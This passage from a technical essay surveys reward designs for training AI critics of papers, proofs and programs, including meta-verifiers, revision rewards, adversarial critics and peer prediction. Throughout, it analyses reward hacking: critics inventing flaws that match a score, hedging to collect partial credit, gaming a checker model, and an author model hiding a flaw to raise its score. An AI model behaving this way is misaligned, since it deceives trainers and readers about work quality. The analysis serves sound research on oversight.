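| Code (F1) | 7.2% | 1.5% | 10.5% |
| Contracts (F1) | 13.8% | 8.9% | 20.1% |
| Stories (biggest problem found) | 78% | 74% | 90% |

The most impressive result is on *Nature*-family papers, where precision rose from 34.0% to 76.3% in fields the critic had never practised on. The grader was again GPT-5.4. The 58.7% also isn't comparable with Claude Opus 4.5's 51% under the original rules of Kim and colleagues, who used 78 papers, let the models read supplementary files and allowed five points instead of eight.

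On code and contracts, nearly all the improvement was in recall. PaperCritic found 17.0% of the known problems in the code, up from 8.9%, and 37.3% of those in the contracts, up from 15.0%. Precision rose by only about one percentage point on each. These two tests count a criticism as correct only if it matches a known problem, so some of the criticisms counted as wrong may be valid. But the results provide no real evidence that PaperCritic makes fewer false criticisms outside science.

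Training the model to imitate good reviews of machine-learning papers made it worse at critiquing everything except research papers. Reinforcement learning then made it better at critiquing that other material than it had been before the imitation training. Imitation may teach a model what reviews of machine-learning papers usually contain, which is of little use for critiquing a contract. A reward for finding real problems leaves the model freer to work out how to find them.

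### Taking the reward apart

To see which parts of the reward mattered, Ryu and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time and retrained the critic.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| No matcher, so precision alone | 65.0% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| No soundness model | 13.1% | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| No substantiveness model | 52.8% | 35.2% | 36.1% |
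| Precision counts only points that match a reference | 22.3% | 47.5% | 25.7% |
| Untrained soundness model | 20.4% | 33.6% | 19.7% |

Without the matcher, the critic becomes an extreme version of critic A. Without the soundness model, it still covers about half the known flaws, but only about one in eight of its points is good. A trainer who measured only coverage would have rated this second critic slightly above the full PaperCritic.

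Without the substantiveness model, the reward no longer depended on whether points were substantive, yet the share that were both sound and substantive went up. Recall fell by 16 percentage points. The team doesn't explain these changes, and with one run per reward, some of the difference could be chance.

In the fifth version, the reward checks only whether a point matches something on the list, not whether it is true. Although it compares meanings instead of words, its F1 of 25.7% is barely better than the similarity reward's 23.7%. One likely reason is that a point can make the same criticism as a reference point but add a false detail. If a reference point says that the tutoring study's control group isn't comparable, a critic could repeat this and add that the authors never mention how they chose the group. The matcher may accept the point even if the paper does describe the choice,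 which would make the point unsound. Most of PaperCritic's advantage therefore seems to come from checking truth directly.

That check has to be reasonably good. In the last version, the soundness model was the small Qwen model without its training on GPT-5.4's judgements, and its scores were unrelated to GPT-5.4's. Precision fell by 27 percentage points and recall by almost 18, even though the matcher hadn't changed. The F1 formula helps to explain the loss of recall. If the soundness model wrongly rejects nearly every point in a review, measured precision and F1 are both close to zero, so the review gets almost no credit for the known flaws it covers.

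### A separate reward for every point

Ryu and colleagues also tried rewarding points one at a time, so that a good point gets credit even in a bad review. In this version, the critic reads the paper and the points it has already made, then either writes one more point or stops.

| What the critic does next | Reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an unsound point or repeats an earlier one | -1 |
| Makes a sound point that isn't substantive | -0.25 |
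| Makes a good point that matches no remaining reference | 0.1 |
| Makes a good point that matches a new reference | 1 |
| Stops with references still uncovered | -0.5 × the share still uncovered |
| Stops with every reference covered | 1 |

(Once the critic has covered every reference, any further point that isn't a repeat gets -0.25.)

This critic did worse than PaperCritic on all three measures, with a precision of 42.3%, a recall of 42.8% and an F1 of 37.1%. The two had scored about the same after imitation alone, so the difference arose during reinforcement learning.

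The values in the table may be part of the problem because they make it risky to report a flaw that isn't on the list. Suppose the critic has covered four of six references, so it would lose 0.17 by stopping. Its next possible point matches none of the remaining references and is either good or unsound. Making the point adds 0.1 if it is good and subtracts 1 if it is unsound, so stopping is better unless the point has at least a 76% chance of being good. Under the F1 reward, critic B faces the same choice and gains on average if that chance is above about 52%.

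Too much caution would explain the lower recall but not the lower precision. The experiment also changed the writing process along with the reward, since this critic wrote its points one at a time while PaperCritic writes the whole review at once. Ryu and colleagues conclude that one reward for the whole review is enough. Their results support that for the reward values they tested, but a scheme that gave more reward for good points missing from the list might do better.

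## Using a second model to check the critic

PaperCritic's soundness model checks a critic's points against the paper. DeepSeek had earlier built a similar check for a critic of mathematical proofs, after noticing that the critic could earn a reward for correct verdicts even if it invented its reasons.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the critic, which they call a verifier. It reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a broadly sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Mathematical experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs on the same scale. If the expert's score is $s$ and the critic's is $s'$, the critic earns

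$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that its answer has the right format.

Suppose the task is to prove that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$. An AI-written proof works out the values for 1, 2 and 3, which are 2, 6 and 12, and concludes that the pattern always holds. The claim is true, but three examples don't prove it, so the expert gives the proof a 0. One critic points this out and also gives a 0. Another critic gives a 0 because it falsely claims that $3^2 + 3$ isn't 12, yet both critics earn the full reward because their scores match the expert's.

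Because there are only three possible scores, a critic can often guess the right one from the general look of a proof. The reward doesn't penalize it for making up a flaw to match the guess.

### Multiplying the score by the quality of the reasons

Shao and colleagues first trained a critic on the score reward alone. Experts then rated its analyses of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team used these ratings to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*. It reads the problem, the proof and the critic's analysis, and rates the analysis on whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the critic's score. Its reward depends on how close its rating is to the expert's.

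Under the rating rules, an analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if the score doesn't fit the flaws or the wording is inaccurate. An analysis that reports no flaws loses nothing for the ones it missed. The critic's new reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required parts and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. The table applies this to four critiques of the proof about $n^2 + n$, and shows what they would earn if the trainer averaged the score and meta rewards instead.

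| What the critic reports | Its score | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof only checks three cases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $3^2 + 3$ isn't 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The proof only checks three cases, a minor gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average gives the same reward to a critic that invents a flaw, one that misses the real flaw, and one that finds the real flaw but underrates it. With the product, only the third keeps some credit, because a critic can't make up for false reasons with a correct score, or for a wrong score with an analysis that says nothing false.

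Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a milder scheme in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained AI judges to pick the better of two chatbot answers. A correct choice scored 1, plus a bonus if the judge's reasons resembled a person's, and a wrong choice scored 0. When the team also gave the bonus after wrong choices, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The difference is small, so it is weak evidence for withholding the bonus after wrong choices.

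There is also some evidence against combining the two rewards at all. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a model to check images, reports that training the verdict and the reasons with separate objectives gave more accurate verdicts than training them jointly. Shao and colleagues report no such comparison for proofs.

### What the meta-verifier lets through

The meta-verifier does not penalise missed flaws, and the score reward does so only when the omission changes the score. A critic can therefore earn the full reward for an incomplete list, for example by reporting one of a proof's two fatal errors and giving the proof a 0. That may be enough for deciding whether a proof is valid, but a research critic is supposed to find the other serious flaws too, so it would need a separate reward for recall.

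The rating of 0.5 for a partly wrong list also rewards critics for hedging. Suppose a critic can detect that one of ten steps is fatally wrong but can't identify which. It scores 0.1 on average if it names one at random, but 0.5 if it objects to all ten, because one objection is right and nine are wrong. Rating the analysis by the share of its objections that are real would remove this advantage.

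On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the critic had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings, so part of the rise could be reward hacking of the kind Ye and Benton saw. Shao and colleagues don't report expert ratings of the improved analyses. The average also includes correct proofs, on which the critic can get a 1 by reporting no flaws, so the average for flawed proofs could be lower.

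### Tests against people's own reasons

Other teams have since used experts' explanations to test similar critics. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems and had experts mark the errors. They graded critics once on the verdict alone and once on the verdict, the reasons and the location of the error. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the expert's, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. The average drop across 11 models and settings was 12.3 percentage points.

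The team then trained a smaller model with each kind of reward. On 94 proofs held out from training, the version rewarded for both its verdict and its reasons rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the version rewarded only for its verdict. This comparison counted only verdicts, so better reasons seem to have led to better verdicts. But the sample is small, and the gain amounts to fewer than five proofs.

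The same problem affects judges of ordinary text. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaJudge, a test for AI judges that choose between two chatbot answers. It splits a person's explanation of their choice into separate reasons and measures how many of those the AI judge also gives. The judge can list at most five reasons, and each can match only one of the person's, so a single vague remark can't cover them all.

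In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The first answer never names the product and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 identified both faults and chose the second answer, giving three of the four reasons a person had given. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer because it had emoji and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters". It gave none of the four reasons and hadn't counted the characters. Across the whole test, the two models chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave nearly 50% fewer of the human reasons.

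Even the best models gave only about 40% of the reasons that people gave, but the test has no figure for how often a second person would give the same ones. Two human reviewers of the same paper seldom make the same points, and a reason that nobody else gave can still be right.

The training results are more informative, because they compare versions of one model on the same test.

| Training reward | Human reasons matched, general tasks | Human reasons matched, creative writing |
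|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25% | 24% |
| Correct choice only | 21% | 17% |
| Correct choice × matching reasons | 37% | 25% |

Training on choices alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and the product reward reduced it almost to zero. With the product reward, the models also chose correctly more often on two other benchmarks. In creative writing, though, the reasons barely improved, and the product reward mostly kept them from getting worse.

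Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The model then made choices that contradicted its reasons, because the reward didn't depend on the choice.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As a critic improves, the proofs it can still learn from become harder, and experts take longer to score each one. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the scoring. Their critic writes $n$ separate analyses of a new proof. If an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks the analysis $m$ times and counts it as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.

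The team then looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If the checks confirm no flaw in any analysis, the label is 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

Take a proof with $n = 4$, $m = 3$ and $k = 2$.

| Analysis | Score | Reported flaw | Checks that confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
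| 1 | 1 | None | No check needed |
| 2 | 0 | Step 3 divides by zero | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Step 5 skips a detail | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 | Step 3 divides by zero | 2 of 3 |

The lowest score is 0, and both analyses that gave it are valid, so the label is 0. If two of the three checks had rejected analysis 4, only one valid analysis would have given a 0, and the proof would have gone to an expert or been thrown away. If the checks had rejected analyses 2, 3 and 4, the proof would have counted as correct.

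Running more analyses makes a flaw much less likely to be missed. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, and the checks are always right. With four analyses, there is a 41% chance that all of them miss it and the flawed proof gets a 1. With sixteen, the chance is about 3%. Kong and colleagues also found that repetition helped. When they accepted a proof only if eight separate readings all accepted it, their critic's rejection rate for invalid proofs rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, and its acceptance rate for valid ones fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

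This calculation assumes that the analyses fail independently. If the critic never notices a certain kind of flaw, running more analyses won't catch it. A proof with that flaw then gets a 1, and the next round of training trains the critic to treat such proofs as correct.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figure. Experts also examined the finished system's best proofs for competition problems, and the problems they judged fully solved all had proofs that had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. This is some evidence that the system's verdicts on correct proofs are reliable, but weaker evidence that the flaws it reports in bad proofs are real.

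### Is checking a critique easier than writing one?

Shao and colleagues argue that their method works because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The critic has to search the whole proof, whereas the meta-verifier can go straight to the step in question. This seems right for a complaint like "step 3 divides by zero", but less obviously so for a complaint that the whole strategy can't work, which may take as much thought to check as to make.

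In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a broader version of the idea on people. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 for each of five tasks. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others read two of those answers, then wrote a critique and their own answer. Others did the same after also reading two critiques. Accuracy rose at each stage, from 66.3% to 82.5% to 90.6% on mathematics.

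A critique of critiques draws on four earlier pieces of work, so it ought to be better. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took about the same total effort.

| Task | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
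| Figure puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

One question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so even the largest lead over a vote of critiques is less than three questions. The participants were faster at critiquing critiques than at critiquing answers in four of the five tasks, which suggests that critiquing critiques was easier. But the experiment doesn't show that another layer of critique is a better use of effort than more critiques of the original answers.

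Results were also uneven when people checked a model that outperformed them. On an advanced English test, people scored 34.4% alone and Qwen2.5-72B scored 65.6%. People who read two of the model's answers scored 67.2%. Those who also read the model's critiques scored 64.1%, and those given a further layer of critique scored 71.9%. Most of the improvement over working alone came from seeing the model's answers.

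Models did worse as checkers of their own work, and in most cases their critiques were no more accurate than their first answers. Qwen2.5-14B ended up right 55.5% of the time after reading one right and one wrong answer, but only 1.1% of the time after reading two wrong ones. A checker that accepts whatever it reads can't catch invented flaws. However, these are small, old models, and the experiments measured only whether the final answer was right, not whether the criticisms were valid.

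Wang, Wang and colleagues measured validity directly on just 49 critiques of chatbot answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the models instead compared each critique's main points with a person's critique of the same answers, the figures rose to 92%, 86% and 73%.

Kong and colleagues' checker, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, shows the same effect. Working alone, it rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs. When it was given the expert's analysis to compare with, it agreed with experts' assessments of other models' critiques 96.7% of the time. So a model that is poor at finding flaws can be an excellent checker if it has the answer. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from experts' ratings but isn't given an expert analysis of the proof, so these high figures don't apply to it.

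### Who checks the checker

The meta-verifier can also be wrong. A third model could check it, and a fourth could check the third, but another layer helps only if it has information or skill that the layers below lack. DeepSeek's final critic can do both its own job and the meta-verifier's. This is convenient, but a model that checks the kind of analysis it writes is likely to miss the mistakes it would make itself.

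In practice, the final check comes from people or a simple rule rather than another model's opinion. DeepSeek uses experts' ratings of analyses, and MetaJudge uses the reasons people wrote down. *OmniVerifier-M1* has the critic mark where the error is, so a simple rule can check the location and no model has to judge the explanation. The experiments with planted flaws showed that a critic can pass this kind of check by objecting to the right passage for the wrong reason.

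Experts also need to stay involved after rating the first batch of analyses. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how closely a judge's reasons would match a person's. When they left it unchanged, its accuracy declined steadily as the judge's writing changed during training. It stayed accurate when they updated it at every step on new output that they could compare with human critiques. A trainer who stops collecting expert ratings, as DeepSeek did in its last two rounds, should at least keep reviewing a sample of the labels to see whether the checker has drifted.

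### From proofs to empirical papers

Proofs suit this method because they contain nearly everything needed to judge them. DeepSeek's scoring rules even deduct points from a proof that relies on a published result without proving it. No empirical paper could meet that standard, because readers can't rerun the experiment from the text.

The method should carry over best to misreadings. If a critic says that the tutoring study didn't assign places by lottery, a checker can look in the methods section. Even this is difficult. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert false claims into human reviews of machine-learning papers. Four existing fact-checking systems could barely tell which reviews contained one, and their answers had a correlation of at most 0.03 with the truth. A language model given worked examples reached 0.61 when it judged single sentences. Training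 on the altered reviews also helped, so a trainer would probably need a checker built for the purpose.

*HalluPeer* covers only claims that can be checked against the reviewed paper. A checker with only the paper would have upheld GPT-5.2's complaint about the undocumented CERN analysis, because the details were missing and the field's norms aren't in the text. The scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues also complained 46 times that AI reviewers' demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. A checker often can't settle such disputes from the paper's text alone.

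A checker can also be given tools and data. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that searches the literature, checks derivations and runs a paper's code where it is available. On 300 papers, it classified 79.2% of claims correctly. It was built to test authors' claims, but the same tools could test a critic's. With the tutoring team's data and code, a checker could test the objection about the drop-outs, but not whether the families who declined tutoring differed in some way that nobody recorded.

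The score half of DeepSeek's reward also transfers badly, because a conference's verdict on a paper is much less dependable than an expert's score for a proof. If a trainer multiplied the quality of a critic's reasons by its agreement with the conference's verdict, a critic that found a fatal flaw in a wrongly accepted paper would earn nothing for it. For empirical papers, it makes more sense to drop the verdict and reward only the criticisms. In the MetaJudge experiments, a model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, but this can't happen when the critic gives no verdict.

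## Rewards that need no labelled flaws

A trainer can reward a critic for what its criticism achieves, without asking anyone which criticisms are good. If a critique of a program is right, a programmer who reads it should be able to fix the program, and the trainer can run tests to check the fix.

### Rewarding the revision

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL without labelled flaws. An author model, Qwen2.5-Coder, writes a program for a competition problem. The critic, which starts as a copy of the author model, writes an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict, and the author model revises its program. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the rewards of several critiques of the same program. The author model stays fixed,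 so any improvement has to come from the critic.

Before this stage, the team trained the critic to imitate critiques that the original model had written while it could see the test results. The table shows how one round of criticism affected Qwen's programs on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns are shares of all programs.

| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong, then fixed | Right, then spoiled |
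|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| After imitation | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| CTRL | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Nearly two-thirds of CTRL's gain over imitation came from breaking fewer correct programs. After five rounds of criticism and revision, 16.2% of the programs passed, about twice as many as without a critic, although CTRL was trained only on single rounds. CTRL also helped GPT-4o, a stronger program-writing model, on the same problems, raising its pass rate from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round. On a set of more recent problems, though, GPT-4o gained more from the untrained critic than from CTRL.

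The reward doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. A critic can blame the wrong line and still earn 1 if the author happens to fix the program on its second try, and a critic that finds the real bug earns nothing if the author can't repair it. Much of this luck will average out over thousands of programs. A bigger problem is that a critic can earn the reward by explaining how to solve the problem from scratch, without finding any flaw. The average similarity between revised and original programs was 0.31 with CTRL's critiques, compared with 0.48 with self-critique. Some programs do need a complete rewrite, but the reward doesn't distinguish critiques that identify flaws from those that only explain a new solution.

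The revised programs also ran out of time more often. On the recent problems, 16.6% did so, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

### Why revision alone wasn't enough

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of the revision reward on school mathematics problems and found that each one distorted the critic. One version gives a reward of 1 if the revised answer is right. Another gives 1 if the revision corrects a wrong answer, but only 0.2 if it leaves a right answer right.

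A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the author's answers are right and the critic can't tell which. If the critic approves an answer, the author leaves it unchanged. If the critic objects, the author keeps a right answer 70% of the time and repairs a wrong one 30% of the time.

| Reward | Average if the critic approves everything | Average if it objects to everything |
|---|---|---|
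| 1 if the revised answer is right | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 1 for a repair, 0.2 for keeping a right answer | 0.13 | 0.19 |

In the experiment, the critic trained with the first reward became too cautious and encouraged the author to keep its answers. The critic trained with the second led the author to fix more wrong answers but also to spoil more right ones. The team also tried subtracting the original answer's mark from the revised answer's. This critic became too cautious as well, as expected, because the subtraction lowers the reward of every critique of the same answer equally and so doesn't change which critique is best.

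In each case, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at the other. Critique-RL therefore has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct, whatever the author does next. In the second, the reward is

$$R = r_{\text{revision}} + \beta\, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $r_{\text{revision}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is right, $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the critic's verdict was right, and $\beta$ sets how much the verdict counts. A further penalty keeps the critic from drifting far from the model that came out of the first stage.

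The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both author and critic.

| Critic | Final answers right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| After imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Revision reward alone (CTRL's method) | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

With a smaller model, removing one part of the method lowered the score only slightly. The full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 47.3% without the verdict in the second stage. So it helps to reward verdicts at some point, but the exact order may not matter much.

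To check whether the successful critiques were also correct, the team gave GPT-4o the reference solutions and 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. GPT-4o rated 93.3% of these critiques as high quality, which suggests that most did not succeed through luck or blind guessing. But the sample leaves out failed critiques and critiques of right answers, where invented flaws would mostly be found.

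The critic also helped a much stronger author less. With feedback from the 7-billion-parameter critic, the accuracy of a Qwen model ten times the critic's size rose only from 79.1% to 80.3%.

### What would count as a better paper

CTRL and Critique-RL don't need anyone to mark where a program or solution goes wrong, but they do need a test of whether the final version is right. A research paper has no such test, so the trainer would need some other measure of improvement.

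Xi, Huang and colleagues trained a critic of news article summaries without labelled flaws. A reward model scored each summary before and after revision. The critic's reward was higher when the revised summary scored higher and when the critic's rating of the original was close to the reward model's. The average score rose from 19.7 without a critic to 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with the trained one. Since the same reward model supplied both the reward and the final scores, some of this gain could be reward hacking.

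For papers, the nearest equivalent is a predicted review score, like the one Wu, Jiang and colleagues describe in CycleResearcher. A critic could then earn its reward by making papers look better. Suppose it correctly objects to the tutoring study's control group. The author model can't go back and run a lottery. It could honestly weaken its claim, but the paper might then score lower because the result is less impressive. Or it could delete the sentence that says parents declined the tutoring. The flaw would remain, but reviewers couldn't see it, and the critic would be rewarded for the rise in the score.

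A false criticism can also improve a paper. If the critic wrongly says the authors never explained how they chose the control group, the author model may still move the explanation somewhere more prominent. The criticism is useful, but a trainer who wants sound criticism shouldn't reward it.

The revision reward suits flaws that an author can repair and a machine can check. If a critic finds a gap in a proof and the author fills it, Lean can verify the new proof. If the critic objects that the tutoring study left out some pupils, the trainer can add them back, provided their scores are available. The trainer should reward the critic if the result changes, even if the paper becomes less publishable. If a finished study has a fatal flaw in its design, there may be no way to improve the paper by revising it.

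### A critic and an author as opponents

A trainer can also reward the critic and the author model for opposite outcomes. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic. The author model writes something, and the critic names an error it probably contains. An outside validator checks only that error. If the validator confirms it, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the author gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

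In one experiment, the author wrote short biographies, the critic picked out facts that looked wrong, and the validator compared them with Wikipedia. Written as a formula, the game is

$$\max_{\text{author}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s, a, c)]$$

where $s$ is the task, $a$ is the author's text, $c$ is the check that the critic proposes, and $R$ is 1 if the text passes the check and 0 if it fails. A biography is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, which is the same as passing the check it is most likely to fail. If the critic can find that one, the validator doesn't have to do the rest.

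Adversarial training raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 65.3% to 88.9%. An older method that checks every fact reached 86.7%, a small difference in a test that covered only 50 people. The adversarial method made far fewer checks during training, about 77,000 compared with 439,000 for the older one.

It also worked on programming, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. With 2,000 training problems, average scores on several benchmarks rose from 55.1% to 56.6%. A method that ran a fixed list of tests reached 55.9% using the full set of about 22,000 problems.

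The critic has to keep learning for this to work. When the team stopped training the critic in the biography experiment, a smaller author model soon passed about 81% of the frozen critic's checks, partly by stating fewer facts. The author model's biographies had a slightly higher share of correct facts than those written against a learning critic (82.5% versus 81.7%) but contained about four fewer correct facts each. A learning critic still found real errors late in training, when about 40% of the facts it named were wrong.

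### Why the opponents still need a validator

Without a validator, there would be no way to decide who wins when the critic claims an error and the author denies it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing the validator's answers with random ones. The resulting share of correct facts was 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%.

No reference work lists a new paper's flaws the way Wikipedia lists people's birthplaces. An AI model that checks criticisms against the paper would be more accurate than random guessing, but perhaps not by enough, since even GPT-5.5 was fairly bad at spotting false review comments in Song and colleagues' test.

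The payoffs are also the same for every confirmed error. Most papers contain a wrong number or a mislabelled figure, so a critic could win nearly every round by reporting trivial errors. The trainer could tell the validator to confirm only errors that damage a main claim, but the validator would then also have to judge importance, which experts often disagree about.

The method's advantage for research is that it needs fewer checks. A trainer with the resources to rerun one analysis per paper, but not twenty, could let the critic choose which one. Even so, 77,000 checks is far more than experts could do, and the reduction would mostly benefit trainers whose validator is a program.

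### Scoring one review by another

Peer prediction needs no validator. Economists proposed it in 2005 as a way to pay people for honest opinions that nobody can verify, such as product ratings. It relies on the idea that two people who have both looked carefully at the same thing should be able to predict each other's reports better than people who haven't. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains the original scheme and extends it to written reviews.

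In the version that trainers of AI models use, a report's score is

$$S = \log P(\text{other} \mid \text{given}) - \log P(\text{other})$$

Here "given" is the report that the trainer wants to score and "other" is a second reviewer's report on the same paper. The score is positive if reading the first report makes the second less surprising. (The 2005 scheme uses only the first term. Subtracting the second doesn't affect which report earns most, but it gives a report that carries no information a score of zero.)

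Take the objection that the tutoring study left out pupils who quit. Suppose each reviewer raises this kind of objection on 30% of studies. When one reviewer raises it, the other does too 60% of the time, and when one doesn't, the other does 17.1% of the time. The first reviewer's scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| First reviewer | Second reviewer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Objects | log(0.60 / 0.30) = 0.69 |
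| Objects | Doesn't object | log(0.40 / 0.70) = -0.56 |
| Doesn't object | Objects | log(0.171 / 0.30) = -0.56 |
| Doesn't object | Doesn't object | log(0.829 / 0.70) = 0.17 |

If the second reviewer is honest, the first earns more on average by being honest too. When the first reviewer has noticed the missing pupils, there is a 60% chance that the second has as well. Objecting then earns 0.19 on average (0.6 × 0.69 - 0.4 × 0.56), while keeping quiet earns -0.27. When the first reviewer has noticed nothing wrong, inventing the objection earns -0.34 on average and keeping quiet earns 0.04.

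It also doesn't pay to object to everything. A reviewer who raises this objection on every study, without reading any of them, averages -0.18.

### When honesty pays

The general result is that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no reviewer can expect to gain by being dishonest while the others are honest. This holds because the logarithm gives the best average score to the prediction that matches the true probabilities, and an honest report is the one that leads to that prediction.

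An honest reviewer's average score over many papers equals the *mutual information* between the two reports, a measure of how much knowing one helps you predict the other. In the example, it is about 0.09. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains that this measure is zero for unrelated reports and falls when somebody garbles one of them. A reviewer who leaves out information or adds random objections therefore expects a lower score.

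The result depends on several assumptions. The other reviewers must be honest and must have read the paper. Different observations must lead to different predictions about what the other reviewer will say, or there would be no reason to report one instead of another. The two reviewers' observations must also be independent given the paper, so that whatever they have in common comes from the paper. And whoever calculates the score must know the probabilities.

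The last assumption long limited peer prediction to simple reports, such as star ratings. Researchers could estimate the probabilities by giving the same people many similar tasks, or they could ask each person to predict what the others would say. Neither approach is practical for a page of text, because nobody can write down the probability of every possible review.

### Using a language model for the probabilities

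A language model can estimate the probability of a whole review by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each word in turn. Lu and colleagues score a review by putting it in the model's prompt and having the model predict a second review of the same paper. The higher the probability the model gives the second review, the higher the first one scores.

However, one review can help predict another merely because they share a writing style or both mention the paper's topic. Lu and colleagues therefore first have a language model rewrite the reviews in a standard form, which removes most differences in style. In a second version of the method, they also show the predicting model the paper's abstract, so that a review gets little credit for repeating it. On ICLR papers, both versions gave human reviews the highest average scores, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's. Including the abstract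 widened the gap between human and AI reviews.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this into a metric called GEM, which uses the formula with both terms, and a version called GEM-S, which includes the abstract. They compared both with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. GEM's scores correlated with the grades at 0.43 and GEM-S's at 0.48. Simply having GPT-4o judge the reviews gave a higher correlation of 0.54, while ROUGE-L's correlation was negative.

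But GPT-4o was much easier to fool. The next test altered human reviews of 300 ICLR papers and measured how many standard deviations the average score moved.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | -1.29 | -0.41 |
| Replace it with an AI review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | -0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o reword it | +0.19 | -0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | -0.07 |

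GPT-4o preferred a review by an AI model that had not seen the paper to a review by a person who had. A critic trained on GPT-4o's scores could learn to write reviews like the AI model's, whereas GEM-S would penalise them.

GEM still gives credit for some things that aren't criticism. Several large models scored higher than human reviewers on both GEM and GEM-S. Xu and colleagues suspected that these models were repeating limitations the authors had admitted. When they also added the authors' stated strengths and weaknesses to the prompt, human reviews scored highest. A trainer using GEM should do the same, or a critic will learn to copy the limitations section.

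### Training on peer prediction

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction as a training reward. The models answered questions instead of reviewing papers, so the team could check the results against known answers held out of training.

Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered each question, one of them under instructions to deceive. A model with 135 million parameters, which the team calls the expert, assigned probabilities to the answers, and each answer's score depended on how much it helped the expert predict the others. The team then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones for DPO.

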